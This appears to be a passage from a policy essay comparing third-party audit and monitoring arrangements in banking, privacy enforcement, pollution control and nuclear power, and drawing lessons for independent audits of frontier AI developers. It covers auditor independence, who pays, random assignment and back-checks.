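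Reform has instead started with a bill on how much capital the big banks must hold, which the government sent to parliament in April 2026. FINMA (2026) welcomed the bill as one of several necessary measures and urged that the rest of the 2025 package follow in full, especially the stronger powers to act before a crisis. The bill did not settle who should appoint regulatory auditors.

economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, is wary of the other proposals. It wants convincing evidence of benefits before the law exposes audit firms to larger fines and new liability, or makes banks change auditors regularly. It also wants to keep the roles of FINMA, the audit overseer and the audit firms clearly separate. The federation speaks for companies that would bear the costs, but its demand for evidence is reasonable. Direct appointment would address the auditor's incentives, but it's not clear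 that it would have saved Credit Suisse, where the supervisor had more trouble getting the bank to change than getting information.

### Britain's skilled person reviews

British regulators still have a version of the power that the Bank of England used against BCCI. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can order an outside expert to review a firm. The expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person", may be an accountant, lawyer, actuary or technology specialist. The PRA uses the power to check that banks and insurers are sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses it mainly to check how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

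A regulator usually orders a review in response to a specific concern. The FCA's rulebook, *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, gives examples including signs of money laundering, doubts about a firm's internal audit department, and a firm that cannot work out its own financial position. A merger or a new computer system can also prompt a review. The FCA may also want someone to design a scheme for compensating customers, or to check that a firm is fixing problems as it promised. Before deciding, the FCA considers whether it has the expertise and staff to do the work itself, and whether it can trust the firm to investigate honestly. If it mainly wants evidence to punish past wrongdoing, it will normally use its own investigators.

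The firm usually chooses the reviewer, but the regulator must approve the choice and may offer a shortlist. The regulator can instead hire the reviewer itself from a standing panel, sometimes after a tender, as the FCA's *Skilled person reviews* explains. It is more likely to do this when the matter is urgent or sensitive, or when one review covers several firms. Either way, the regulator sets the scope and the firm pays.

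The FCA checks proposed reviewers for conflicts of interest. Someone who helped build a firm's information system, for example, may not be the right person to judge whether it works. The FCA may still approve the firm's existing auditor where that saves money, much as the Bank of England chose Price Waterhouse.

When the firm has hired the reviewer, the report normally goes to the FCA through the firm, which can comment in writing before the FCA sees it. This lets the firm correct mistakes. It also gives the firm a chance to argue the reviewer out of an awkward finding. The FCA's main protection is the contract between them, which has to contain several terms for the regulator's benefit:

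- The reviewer must be free to tell the FCA about serious breaches and threats to the firm's survival, and the firm gives up any right to confidentiality that would prevent this.
- The FCA can ask for interim reports, working papers and any drafts the firm has seen, so it can find out what changed between the draft and the final version.
- The FCA can enforce these terms in court, and the firm and the reviewer cannot alter them without its consent.

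The FCA can also discuss the final report with the reviewer without the firm present. The report remains confidential. The reviewer may not pass on confidential information without legal authority, and the regulators publish only the number of reviews each quarter and their total cost each year.

| 2025/26 | FCA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews ordered | 31 | 14 |
| Reviewer hired directly by the regulator | 5 | 0 |
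| Reported cost | £47.6 million (19 completed reviews) | £7.0 million (14 reviews ordered, partly estimated) |
| Average cost | £2.5 million | £0.5 million |

The two cost figures aren't directly comparable, because the FCA counts reviews that finished during the year, including money spent on them in earlier years, while the PRA counts those it ordered during the year. Financial crime was the subject of 12 of the FCA's 31 reviews, more than any other. The PRA had ordered 28 reviews the year before, at a cost of £22.2 million, and hired the reviewer itself for five of them. It attributes part of the fall in cost to cheaper reviews of the data that firms report to it.

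Costs also vary widely around the average. Three of the FCA's completed reviews concerned insurers or insurance brokers and cost about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The other 16 therefore cost nearly £3 million each on average.

The British regulators still rarely hire reviewers directly. Between April and June 2026 the FCA ordered eight more reviews and hired none of the reviewers itself. The PRA ordered four in the quarter to the end of May and hired one reviewer directly, according to its quarterly figures.

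### Independence, cost and the supervisor's judgement

A Swiss regulatory auditor has a continuing relationship with the bank that pays it, and could lose the client by writing a harsh report. A British reviewer is hired for one job and needs the regulator's approval to get it. That gives it a reason to satisfy the regulator as well as the firm, particularly in a small market. Only 11 reviewers did all 31 of the FCA's reviews in 2025/26, so most of them presumably hope to be approved again. But the firms under review chose the reviewer in 26 of the 31 cases, and they might be less likely to nominate one with a reputation for being tough. British reviewers are therefore more independent of the firms they review than Swiss auditors are, though less so than the regulator's power of appointment suggests. Switzerland has an advantage in licensing, because the FAOA inspects regulatory auditors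 whether or not anyone has complained about them. When Britain revised its system in 2013, the law firm HSF Kramer (2013) criticized the new guidance for saying so little about how regulators would monitor the quality and cost of reviewers' work.

Ordinary Swiss banks pay for regular audits even when nothing seems wrong, which spreads the cost across the banking system and gives FINMA reports on banks that nobody suspected. In Britain, the cost falls on a few firms and the supervisor can ask a much more specific question, but only after someone notices a reason to ask it. A government with only a handful of frontier AI developers to watch could afford both regular audits of each company and special reviews ordered after an incident.

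The supervisor's own competence is a bigger obstacle than money. The FCA may order a skilled person review because it lacks the expertise to do the work, and then has to judge a report on a subject it does not fully understand. It can ask for the working papers but, according to its rulebook, will not need them in most cases. FINMA at least receives reports that follow a common programme, so its staff can compare banks with one another and check the reports against their own inspections. An AI supervisor would have few companies to compare, and the tests would change with each generation of models. It would need enough technical staff to rerun some of the auditor's tests and to recognize when an auditor's cautious remark needs an urgent reply, which Barnes did not.

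## Reviewers hired under government orders: Facebook and US banks

British regulators can order a section 166 review of a firm they supervise. American agencies often get a similar review by settling a case. An agency accuses a company of breaking the law, and the company, usually without admitting it, agrees to a consent order, a set of binding promises that can last for decades. The order may require the company to hire an outside reviewer to check whether it is keeping its other promises. The company typically picks and pays the reviewer, and the agency approves the choice and receives the report. If the company breaks the order, the agency can seek penalties.

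A settlement that requires a large company to hire a reviewer lets an agency with few staff watch the company for years at little public expense, and the company avoids a trial. Accounting and security firms have built a lucrative business on such work, according to the abstract in PogoWasRight's *Hoofnagle on Assessing the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*. A government could also use a settlement to place a reviewer at an AI developer, even if no law required AI audits.

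### Facebook's first order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that Facebook had broken its privacy promises to users, and the two settled in 2011. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012), Facebook had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it, first after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook picked the assessor, who needed at least three years' experience in privacy and the approval of an FTC official.

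The order required the assessor to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they were adequate, and certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance. It did not require the assessor to list weaknesses. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment but kept the later ones unless the FTC asked for them.

Facebook chose PwC, the successor to BCCI's auditor, Price Waterhouse. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that the first assessment took a team of 13 people 15 weeks at the company's headquarters and included more than 65 meetings. PwC spent that time testing a statement written by Facebook's managers, called "Management's Assertion". The managers claimed that the privacy programme was in place and working, judged by "company-specific" criteria that Facebook had adapted from an accounting framework. PwC asked questions, observed procedures and inspected a sample of evidence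 to check this claim. It did not examine whether Facebook obeyed privacy laws.

An assessor who works like this can approve every control on the list and still miss a risk that those controls handle badly. Facebook, for example, let outside developers build apps that collected users' data. The 2013 assessment gives two examples of how Facebook watched for misuse: user complaints, and checks for apps without a working link to a privacy policy. Neither was likely to catch a developer who posted a privacy policy and then quietly sold the data.

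PwC included a caveat about device makers, some of which had access to users' personal information, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. PwC still concluded that Facebook's controls were effective, and reached the same conclusion in 2015 and 2017.

Facebook had been buying other companies, and FTC staff complained in an email, which the privacy group EPIC (2018) later obtained, that PwC's 2015 report "does not demonstrate whether and how Facebook addressed the impact of acquisitions". The staff asked for PwC to verify this in detail. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", which forwarded it to the FTC (Facebook, 2015). PwC confirmed that it had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls, and offered to talk to the staff directly. When the FTC asked about acquisitions again in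 2017, PwC replied with a short letter stating that Facebook's explanation matched the controls PwC had tested.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users through an outside developer's personality quiz. According to CBS News, Facebook executives learned of this in December 2015 and did not tell the users at the time. The next assessment, PwC (2017), covered the two years to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked with "sufficient effectiveness" throughout.

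CBS News could not tell from the assessment whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. Either PwC missed the most important privacy failure of the period because its client did not disclose it, or PwC knew about the failure and still judged Facebook's controls effective. The app developer had collected most of the data before this assessment period began, but PwC had also approved the controls in place at that time.

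The public saw the assessment only because EPIC filed a freedom-of-information request in March 2018, as the scandal broke. The FTC released a redacted copy of the 54-page document. According to the Daily Herald, the redactions hid exactly what PwC had studied. Facebook had argued for secrecy with the first assessment, saying the details would show hackers the limits of its privacy programme and let competitors copy its methods or PwC's. The worry about hackers is reasonable, but the redactions also made it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough PwC's tests had been.

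Critics objected more to the method of these assessments than to PwC. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, classified the reports as "attestations" that rest on the company's own assertions. She urged the FTC to reject such vague and self-selected reporting, according to IAPP's *New white paper explores FTC privacy audits*. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor, had warned that policymakers mistakenly believed the assessments were as rigorous as formal audits.

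### The second order, clause by clause

In July 2019 the US government sued Facebook for violating the 2012 order. Among other things, it alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, though PwC had approved the programme three times. Facebook neither admitted nor denied this, but it paid $5 billion and accepted a stricter order. A court approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC issued its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) four days later, with two of the five commissioners dissenting.

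| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with approval from the FTC and a committee of independent directors |
| Who can remove the assessor | No rule | Facebook, if a majority of that committee agrees |
| What the assessor must conclude | That the controls are effective | Whether the programme meets the order, and where its gaps and weaknesses are |
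| What evidence it needs | Whatever the profession's standards require | Specific evidence, with an explanation of why it suffices; no finding may rest primarily on managers' statements |
| What Facebook must tell the assessor | No rule | All material facts, and any relevant material that isn't legally privileged |
| Who receives the reports | The FTC gets the first, and later ones on request | The FTC gets every report within 10 days of completion |
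| Who holds the supporting papers | Facebook, which must show them to the FTC on request | Facebook and the assessor; the assessor may not withhold any as confidential or privileged |
| Which companies the assessment covers | Facebook, Inc. | Facebook and WhatsApp |

Several of these clauses respond to specific failures. The last one closes part of the gap that the FTC's staff found in 2015. To address the problem of companies hiding bad news from their assessors, a separate clause requires Facebook to report to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside company probably obtained or used the data of 500 or more users in breach of Facebook's rules. Had the rule been in force then, PwC and the FTC should have heard about Cambridge Analytica by early 2016.

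The 2020 order is also meant to give the assessor support from within Facebook's board. The assessor meets the directors' committee at least every quarter, partly without managers present. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled most of the shareholders' votes and could have removed directors who took the assessor's side. The order therefore made Facebook change its charter so that removing a committee member for good-faith work on privacy takes two-thirds of the votes, more than Zuckerberg had. Zuckerberg must also certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, much as chief executives certify their companies' accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He may, however, rely on summaries and on certificates from his staff.

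The FTC let Facebook make the first choice of assessor and required it to pay the bill. Facebook hired Protiviti, a consulting firm, which stated in its first assessment that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions, as the order required. Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses", according to Insurance Journal (2023).

The public then got two accounts of how serious these were. Facebook's chief privacy officer for products gave the company's version in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021). He wrote that the foundations of a good programme were in place and that the recommendations were what one would expect for a young programme of such complexity. The assessor wanted stronger oversight by the privacy department, better documentation and more automated safeguards.

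In May 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it accused Facebook, by then called Meta, of failing to comply with the order. FTC staff had investigated and concluded that the number and seriousness of the gaps created "substantial risks to the public". However, the FTC blacked out so much of its public filing that readers could not tell what the gaps were, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three* (2023) points out. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether Protti had played down the report or the FTC had exaggerated it.

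The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from children's data and to restrict its use of facial recognition. Meta called the action baseless and said it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading programme. By January 2025, three and a half years after Protiviti's report, the docket in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) listed a decision about whether the FTC had the authority to make these changes to the order. Protiviti's assessment gave the FTC much more usable information than PwC's had, but the FTC still had to fight over what action it could take in response.

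### The Independent Foreclosure Review

Bank regulators tried a much larger version of the same arrangement after the 2008 financial crisis. Mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and handle foreclosures, had taken people's homes using faulty paperwork. In April 2011, federal regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire consultants to find errors in their files and identify borrowers who had lost money (Evans, 2013, *Foreclosure Review*). They later issued orders against two more servicers. Evans testified to the Senate for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

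The regulators were more open about the method than the FTC had been with Facebook. According to the Federal Reserve, one of the regulators, they approved the engagement letters setting out how each consultant would examine the files, and posted them online.

The delays were not all the consultants' fault. More than 4 million borrowers were eligible for a review, and each foreclosure could involve state law, federal law and the servicer's own rules for modifying loans. Consultants reported as many as 16,000 test questions in some instances, according to Mondaq's *GAO Releases Report on Independent Foreclosure Review*. The regulators also kept extending the deadline for borrowers to ask for a review.

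The regulators ended most of the reviews after the consultants had earned about $2 billion and finished only about 100,000 files. In January 2013 they announced deals with 11 of the 14 servicers so that borrowers would be paid sooner, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013). Rising costs were another reason, according to DS News. The other three servicers, with 450,000 borrowers, continued their reviews, but soon only one was still reviewing files.

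Under the new deals, servicers paid $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and provided $6 billion of other help, such as easier loan terms, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014). The cash averaged less than $900 per borrower. Servicers sorted borrowers into broad categories to set the payments, so most people got a cheque without anyone establishing whether an error had harmed them. The reviews meant to measure the harm had not finished, so the regulators had settled on the basis of "incomplete information", according to HousingWire's *Mortgage servicing foreclosure review faults subpar regulation*.

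The GAO put much of the responsibility on the regulators. It recommended that they supervise the consultants' sampling methods more closely and check centrally that the consultants were working consistently. Without those checks, two borrowers with the same complaint could get different answers because their servicers had hired different firms. The GAO also wanted the regulators to tell the public more about progress. An agency that hires several AI auditors, or lets developers hire them, would need to set common tests and a budget before the work starts. Otherwise, much of the money may go to evidence that the agency can't compare or use.

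### New York's cases against consultants

Settlements in New York showed how a bank can influence a report before the regulator reads it. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Services, settled with three consulting firms over reports about banks' controls on money laundering or their dealings with countries under US sanctions.

| Consultant | Bank it reviewed | Settlement | Payment | Time barred from new work |
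|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Financial Advisory Services | Standard Chartered | 2013 | $10 million | Up to 1 year |
| PwC's regulatory advisory unit | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ | 2014 | $25 million | 2 years |
| Promontory Financial Group | Standard Chartered | 2015 | $15 million | 6 months |

Deloitte reviewed Standard Chartered's New York branch in 2004 and 2005. It removed a recommendation on preventing money laundering from its final report, mainly because the bank objected, according to International Accounting Bulletin. It also showed Standard Chartered confidential information from its other bank clients, according to Associated Press' *NY regulators fault Deloitte's bank consulting* (2013). Investigators found no evidence that Deloitte had helped the bank launder money.

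PwC reviewed a bank's past payments. The bank had told staff to remove from payment messages any information that would have revealed links to sanctioned countries. PwC wrote in a draft that it would have done the review differently had it known this from the start. After the bank objected, PwC replaced the warning with a statement that its method had been appropriate. New York accused Promontory, a firm founded by a former head of the national bank regulator, of softening its reports at the request of Standard Chartered and its lawyers.

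The firms conceded little. Deloitte stressed that the agreement was voluntary and concerned only one of its businesses, according to Associated Press' *Regulators say Deloitte unit agrees to 1-year ban* (2013). PwC replied that the case involved a single project more than six years old, and that its report had disclosed the relevant facts. Promontory first promised to fight in court, then acknowledged that some of its work had not met the department's "current requirements", which left open whether the work had met the standards in force when it was done.

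These replies have some merit, since good reports often change after a client corrects a draft. But someone who reads only the final report can't tell whether the client corrected errors or had warnings removed. New York discovered the changes only years later, through investigations of the banks' past conduct.

Deloitte's settlement therefore included a code of conduct for consultants whom banks hire under the department's orders. Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year* reports that the bank and the consultant must disclose the consultant's earlier work for the bank. The consultant must reach its own conclusions and list the bank employees who commented substantively on drafts. The department can also talk to the consultant without the bank present. An AI agency could copy these rules almost word for word. They cost little to follow, and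 the list of employees shows the regulator whom to question about a change.

The penalties probably had less effect. Deloitte's $10 million payment was roughly twice its fees from Standard Chartered, and the ban affected only a handful of possible projects, according to an unnamed person in a news report that Comsure reposted. The unit made up 5% of a business with $13 billion in annual revenue. A firm that size could treat an occasional $10 million payment as a cost of keeping clients happy, if it was willing to accept the publicity.

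### The monitor's report on HSBC

Prosecutors also make companies hire reviewers, whom they call monitors. In December 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money through it and had handled payments for sanctioned countries. It agreed to pay about $1.9 billion and accept a monitor, and the Justice Department agreed to drop the criminal charges after five years if HSBC kept its promises. The monitor was Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, and HSBC paid for his work.

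Cherkasky produced a report of about 1,000 pages in January 2015. The Justice Department filed it with the court under seal, along with a short public summary. The public learned from the summary that he thought HSBC was improving too slowly, and that managers in part of its US business had resisted criticism from the bank's internal auditors. Hubert Dean Moore, a customer in a dispute with HSBC over his mortgage, wrote to the judge and asked to see the full report.

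HSBC and the Justice Department objected to the report's release, arguing that employees would be less frank with the monitor if their words might become public, and that criminals could use the report to find the bank's weak points. They also feared that foreign regulators would stop sharing information. The judge, John Gleeson, thought redactions could deal with these problems, and in 2016 he ordered the release of an edited version.

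A federal appeals court reversed Gleeson's order in July 2017. Americans have a right to see many court documents, but only those that help a court do its job. The judges held that prosecutors were responsible for supervising this kind of agreement, and that a court could not step in without some sign of misconduct. Since Gleeson had no role in judging whether HSBC was complying, the monitor's report was not a judicial document and the public had no right to see it. The ruling had little to do with whether publication would be harmful. One of the judges, Rosemary Pooler, agreed with the result but urged Congress to consider giving courts a larger role.

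The agreement expired in December 2017, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The public had to accept the prosecutors' judgement that HSBC had done enough, without seeing the evidence from the only outsider who had spent years checking the bank.

### The reviewer's client and the agency's staff

In all of these cases the company under review paid the reviewer, and in most of them it also chose the reviewer, subject to the agency's approval. Reviewers could still hope for repeat business, since PwC and Deloitte also sell audits, tax advice and consulting to the kinds of firms they review under orders. In 2013, after the foreclosure review collapsed, Senate Democrats urged federal regulators to rethink how they used consultants.

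Paying the reviewer from public funds would remove part of this problem, but it would not have helped the FTC's staff find out what PwC had tested at Facebook. They asked a good question and got an answer they could not easily check. William Kovacic, a former Republican FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to oversee privacy "on the cheap". The 2020 order gives the FTC access to all the assessor's papers, but the agency needs staff with the time and knowledge to read them.

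For AI, an agency would need people who can repeat a sample of the auditor's tests on the developer's own systems. With only a few frontier developers, this would cost far less than reviewing millions of foreclosures. It would also give the auditor a reason to be careful no matter who pays, because the agency's check might expose a softened finding.

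## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays

The American and British cases suggest that auditors go easy on the companies that choose and pay them, but they don't prove it, because nobody can compare Andersen's audit of Enron with the one it would have done if someone else had paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made a similar comparison among factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For two years, they gave some factories a randomly chosen auditor whom the factory did not pay, while the others kept hiring their own. Independent engineers then measured pollution at both groups of factories.

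### The system before the experiment

Gujarat has about 5% of India's population, produces 19% of its registered manufacturing output, and contains three of its five most polluted rivers. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) regulates about 20,000 plants. The state's High Court thought the board's inspections had failed, so in 1996 it ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons. They sampled the waste water and the gases in the boiler chimney, then reported to the plant and to GPCB. Most of the plants in the later experiment made textiles.

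The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Congress set no such limit for American audit firms after Enron. GPCB could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and could close a plant or cut off its electricity if the plant broke pollution limits.

But a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), according to interviews with auditors and plants. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. Some auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit, according to *Truth-telling by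 third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder.

GPCB thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a token review. Plant owners then unsuccessfully asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that GPCB never followed them up.

### How the experiment worked

The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

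- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings the engineers would choose.
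- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

To test the auditors' honesty, the researchers ran back-checks at plants in both groups near the end of the second year. They had not told the auditors that the back-checks would include plants under the old system. To see whether pollution had changed, they sent engineers to take samples at 408 of the plants about six months after the last audits.

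### What the auditors reported and what the plants did

The clearest evidence of cheating came from readings of suspended particles, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where back-checks found 19%. The true readings were widely scattered, so the auditors appear to have made up numbers that were just good enough to pass.

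Across all the pollutants, 29% of the readings in old-system audits falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Its auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for suspended particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from the new system attracting more honest firms. The result also counts against an accountant's claim to the Senate in 1933 that conscience audited his profession, because these firms' consciences were presumably the same at both kinds of plant.

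The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. Some of the estimate depends on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up had been far above those limits.

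GPCB's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face these penalties even if its auditor reported honestly.

The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections, raising the average from 1.4 to 3.1 a year at a random half of a larger group of plants. In Duflo and colleagues' preliminary results, GPCB issued more warnings to these plants but not significantly more of the costly penalties, and the estimated effect on pollution was about half that of the audit reform and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If a government wants audits to change how AI developers behave, it needs to be willing to penalize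 them as well as get better reports.

### Why the parts work together

The researchers could not tell how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced random assignment, the central fund and back-checks together and had too few plants to test them separately. They had slightly more evidence about the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution jumped in the new system at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and did not jump in the old one. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else might have changed at the same time.

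Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose that an auditor finds a plant over the limit and is tempted to report otherwise. Let q be the added chance of losing the client by reporting honestly, and V the value of the client's future business. Honesty then costs the auditor qV on average. Let b be the chance that someone detects a false report, and L the penalty for it, so that lying costs bL on average. A false report pays when

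qV > bL

The table uses invented numbers, with V at 100 and L at 500.

| | q | b | Cost of honesty (qV) | Cost of lying (bL) | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses auditor, few checks | 0.6 | 0.02 | 60 | 10 | Yes |
| Random assignment only | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Back-checks only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60 | 100 | No |
| Both | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 100 | No |

With these numbers, either reform is enough on its own, but it could fail if the numbers changed. Under random assignment without back-checks, a bribe worth more than 10 would make lying profitable again. Under back-checks without random assignment, lying would become profitable again if the client were worth 200 instead of 100, because honesty would then cost the auditor 120. Clients can become very valuable: Andersen thought that Enron might one day pay it $100 million a year. With both reforms, the plant would have to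 offer a bribe of more than 100 to make lying profitable.

The formula leaves out the auditor's conscience and the money saved by not doing the work. That saving mattered in Gujarat, where auditors almost had to invent readings because the fee was below the cost of sampling. Higher pay alone would probably not have fixed this, because an auditor whose work no one checks can keep the extra money and still invent readings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

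Some evidence about repeat business comes from credit rating agencies, which assess how likely companies are to repay their debts. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

An auditor's good reputation only partly protects against bad audits. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that some of Gujarat's auditors did good work even under the old system. These auditors appeared to earn more, although the estimates were imprecise, and their clients suffered fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that they used their reputations to shield selected clients from GPCB. A respected AI auditor could likewise audit most developers carefully and use the resulting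 trust to protect its best client.

### What happened to the reform

GPCB formally approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software, introduced that March, that assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor GPCB officials can decide who audits a particular plant. Plants still pay for the audit, but the price is fixed, and they can't shop around for a lenient auditor or bargain the fee down.

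The account by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, doesn't include measurements of audit accuracy since 2015. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the gains might shrink over time, for instance if the engineers doing back-checks began to collude with the auditors. They also tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, but they put little weight on the exact figures.

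In August 2025, India's national environment ministry issued the Environment Audit Rules, which assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in how authority is allocated could undermine the auditors' credibility.

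### Copying the experiment for AI

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because the market was large. The researchers had hundreds of plants and between 34 and 42 audit firms, so an auditor had little reason to please any one plant. In a country with half a dozen frontier developers and a few capable auditors, each auditor could expect to be assigned the same developer again soon, and might hope to sell it other services in the meantime, so q would not fall to zero. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, warns that developers may have only a narrow group of auditors to select from, and recommends giving early access to auditors the developer did not select.

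With so few companies, preventing developers from choosing their own auditors matters more than making the choice random. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) examines a system in which a public body appoints private auditors. According to the paper, this would likely reduce conflicts of interest but cause delays, and private auditors might get less access to evidence than officials would. Changing auditors every year would add to the delays, because a new team might spend months learning how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors have a lot to learn about each client.

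Brundage and colleagues accept that the small pool of AI experts may require unusual safeguards. They want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on the other services auditors can sell to developers. Both would help keep q low.

The central fund is easier to copy. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for outside audits of AI systems, recommends that a regulator choose the auditors or that a common fund pay them. A levy on developers could finance the fund, much as listed companies pay for the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor's payment should not depend on the result. Gujarat's bonus is compatible with that rule, because auditors earned the same for an accurate report whether the plant was clean or dirty.

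An AI agency would find it harder than GPCB to make a credible threat of severe penalties. GPCB could strike off one pollution auditor and still have dozens left, while an AI agency would be as reluctant to lose an auditor as regulators are to lose one of the Big Four. Suppose the agency could credibly threaten a penalty of only 100 instead of 500. If the developer still chose its auditor, with q at 0.6 and V at 100, the agency would have to catch more than 60% of false reports to make lying unprofitable.

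Back-checks are also less effective without a simple physical reading. AI is easier to re-measure than smoke in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model and a second team can repeat the auditor's tests on it. But scores on tests of dangerous abilities depend partly on how skilfully the testers draw those abilities out, so a second team might find something that an honest first team missed. Auditors also have to make judgments on which competent people can disagree, such as whether managers would really delay a launch. A bonus for matching the second team's opinion would encourage auditors to guess that opinion.

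An AI agency should therefore use back-checks that carry penalties only to verify facts: whether the auditor ran the tests it listed on the right version of the model, and whether the developer's records support the auditor's report. These checks would catch an auditor who, like many in Gujarat, skipped some measurements, but they would not settle how dangerous a model is.

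## Nuclear power: confidential peer reviews shared with the regulator

Gujarat's auditors worked either for a single factory or for a central fund, whereas the inspectors of American nuclear plants work for all the plants together. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the utilities fund, examines and grades every commercial nuclear plant in the country and keeps the results from the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, can read the evaluations only on unusual terms.

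### Why the utilities founded INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but nobody had made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that a presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and that the industry should set and police its own, higher standards. The utilities' chief executives incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the commission published its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

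The utilities also had a financial reason to act. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor must help pay. Each utility therefore had a reason to care how well the others trained their operators. Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realize they were insuring one another.

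### How INPO grades a plant

INPO's evaluation teams combine its own staff with experienced people from other utilities. A team usually spends about two weeks on site, watching operators and maintenance crews and comparing their work with INPO's standards, which are stricter than the NRC's rules. In 1991 GAO reported that INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months. INPO has no legal right to enter a plant, so its access depends on the utility's membership.

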